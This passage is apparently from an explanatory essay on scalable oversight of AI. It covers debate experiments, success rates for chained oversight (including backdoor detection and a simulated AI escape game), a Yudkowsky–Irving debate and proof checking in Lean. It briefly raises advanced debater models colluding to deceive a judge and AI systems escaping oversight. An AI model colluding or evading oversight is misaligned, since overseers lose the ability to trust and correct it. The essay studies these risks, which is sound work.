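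On a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, the judge's strength made little difference. The researchers assumed that the two debaters oppose each other, but noted that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversaw a stronger one, until the chain covered the whole gap. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. More steps make each gap smaller but also add chances to fail. For a total gap of 400 points in general rating, success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. These rates fall further when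 the overseen system is stronger.

Each level in this chain is a stronger model than the last, whereas each level in a decomposition tree consists of smaller claims. If a chain had two equally difficult steps, each would have to succeed 72% of the time for the whole chain to succeed 51.7% of the time. The 51.7% figure doesn't measure how many questions the judge answered, or how many it would need to answer for a deeper argument. The developers also can't simply repeat the process and take a vote, because a failed step may leave them with an overseer they shouldn't trust.

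An experiment like this one could estimate how often a judge answers a leaf correctly against debaters of a given strength, and the query bounds would then give the number of answers needed. But if the gap between judge and debaters lowers the judge's accuracy on some leaves below one half, repeating those queries makes the combined answers less accurate.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of proposals for aligning advanced AI, debated scalable oversight with Geoffrey Irving at a conference in August 2026. In the transcript that gustaf published in November 2026, Yudkowsky opened by saying that current human institutions can't achieve superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people. Irving, now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution, indicated that he strongly disagreed.

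Yudkowsky argued in earlier writing that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns to satisfy them perfectly will learn to produce those errors too. If that is right, an overseer with time to answer all 59,049 leaves could still be wrong about the root. A protocol that reached the same verdict with 1,000 answers would save queries but would not correct the error.

Irving's work treats the same problem as partly solvable. The proposal to let Bob overrule some answers starts from the assumption that people make systematic errors, so the question is which arguments would still work despite them. The proposal therefore depends on two assumptions. The first is that people's errors are rare enough on the questions a debate produces, and the second is that enough of the important arguments can tolerate errors at that rate. Experiments can test the first, at least on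 questions with known answers. The second requires arguments in which no small set of answers decides the result.

### Are real arguments stable?

In the same discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving listed three requirements for an argument: stability, compactness and what he called A-provability, meaning that Alice knows how to answer the claims correctly. Stability alone would be too easy to achieve. Almost any problem can be rewritten as a polynomial over a finite field, which spreads the answer over many points that each provide some evidence. But Alice might be unable to compute the values at those points, so she couldn't defend the rewritten argument.

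Empirical claims seem the best candidates for stable arguments, since scientists can often support them in several ways. However, a clear majority of papers can be stable without being good evidence. If each of 99 papers independently has a 60% chance of reaching the right conclusion, the majority is right 98% of the time. If they all analyse the same dataset and are therefore either all right or all wrong, the majority is right only 60% of the time. In both cases, debate can establish what most of the papers found, but its guarantees assume that the rule for combining their findings is sound. The post version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives this as a reason why debate may not work for alignment research, because existing protocols have no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

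Code is usually as delicate as a mathematical proof, since one wrong line can make a program unsafe. If a proof had 59,049 steps and each required a separate black-box judgement, any protocol would need at least 57,868 queries for a 1% error rate.

For many such arguments, a formal proof checker can replace the judge. A proof written in Lean still has many steps, but Lean checks them by fixed rules, which takes no human time. Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* links to two recent examples: a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic's model Claude, and Google DeepMind's formal verification of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. At one minute per line, a person would need more than 100 years of full-time work to read the Fermat proof.

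This removes judgement queries only where the leaves are formal steps. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if each of its 243 clauses does what the client wanted. A program can combine the verdicts with an AND, but a person still has to judge every clause.

Verified software also needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and a person has to decide whether it captures the intended behaviour. If the specification had 30 requirements, a judge with 80% accuracy and independent errors would need 27 answers for each, or 810 in total, to be 99% sure of judging them all correctly. At a minute per answer, that would take 13.5 hours, regardless of the length of the program and its proof.

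The proof checker can also contain mistakes. Shapira links to a report of a bug that let someone prove a false statement in Lean. The bug was in the kernel, the core program that checks proofs. An overseer can reduce this risk by running the same proof through independently written checkers. Once programmers find such a bug, they can correct it much more easily than a systematic error in human judgement, because the rules for checking proofs are public and exact.
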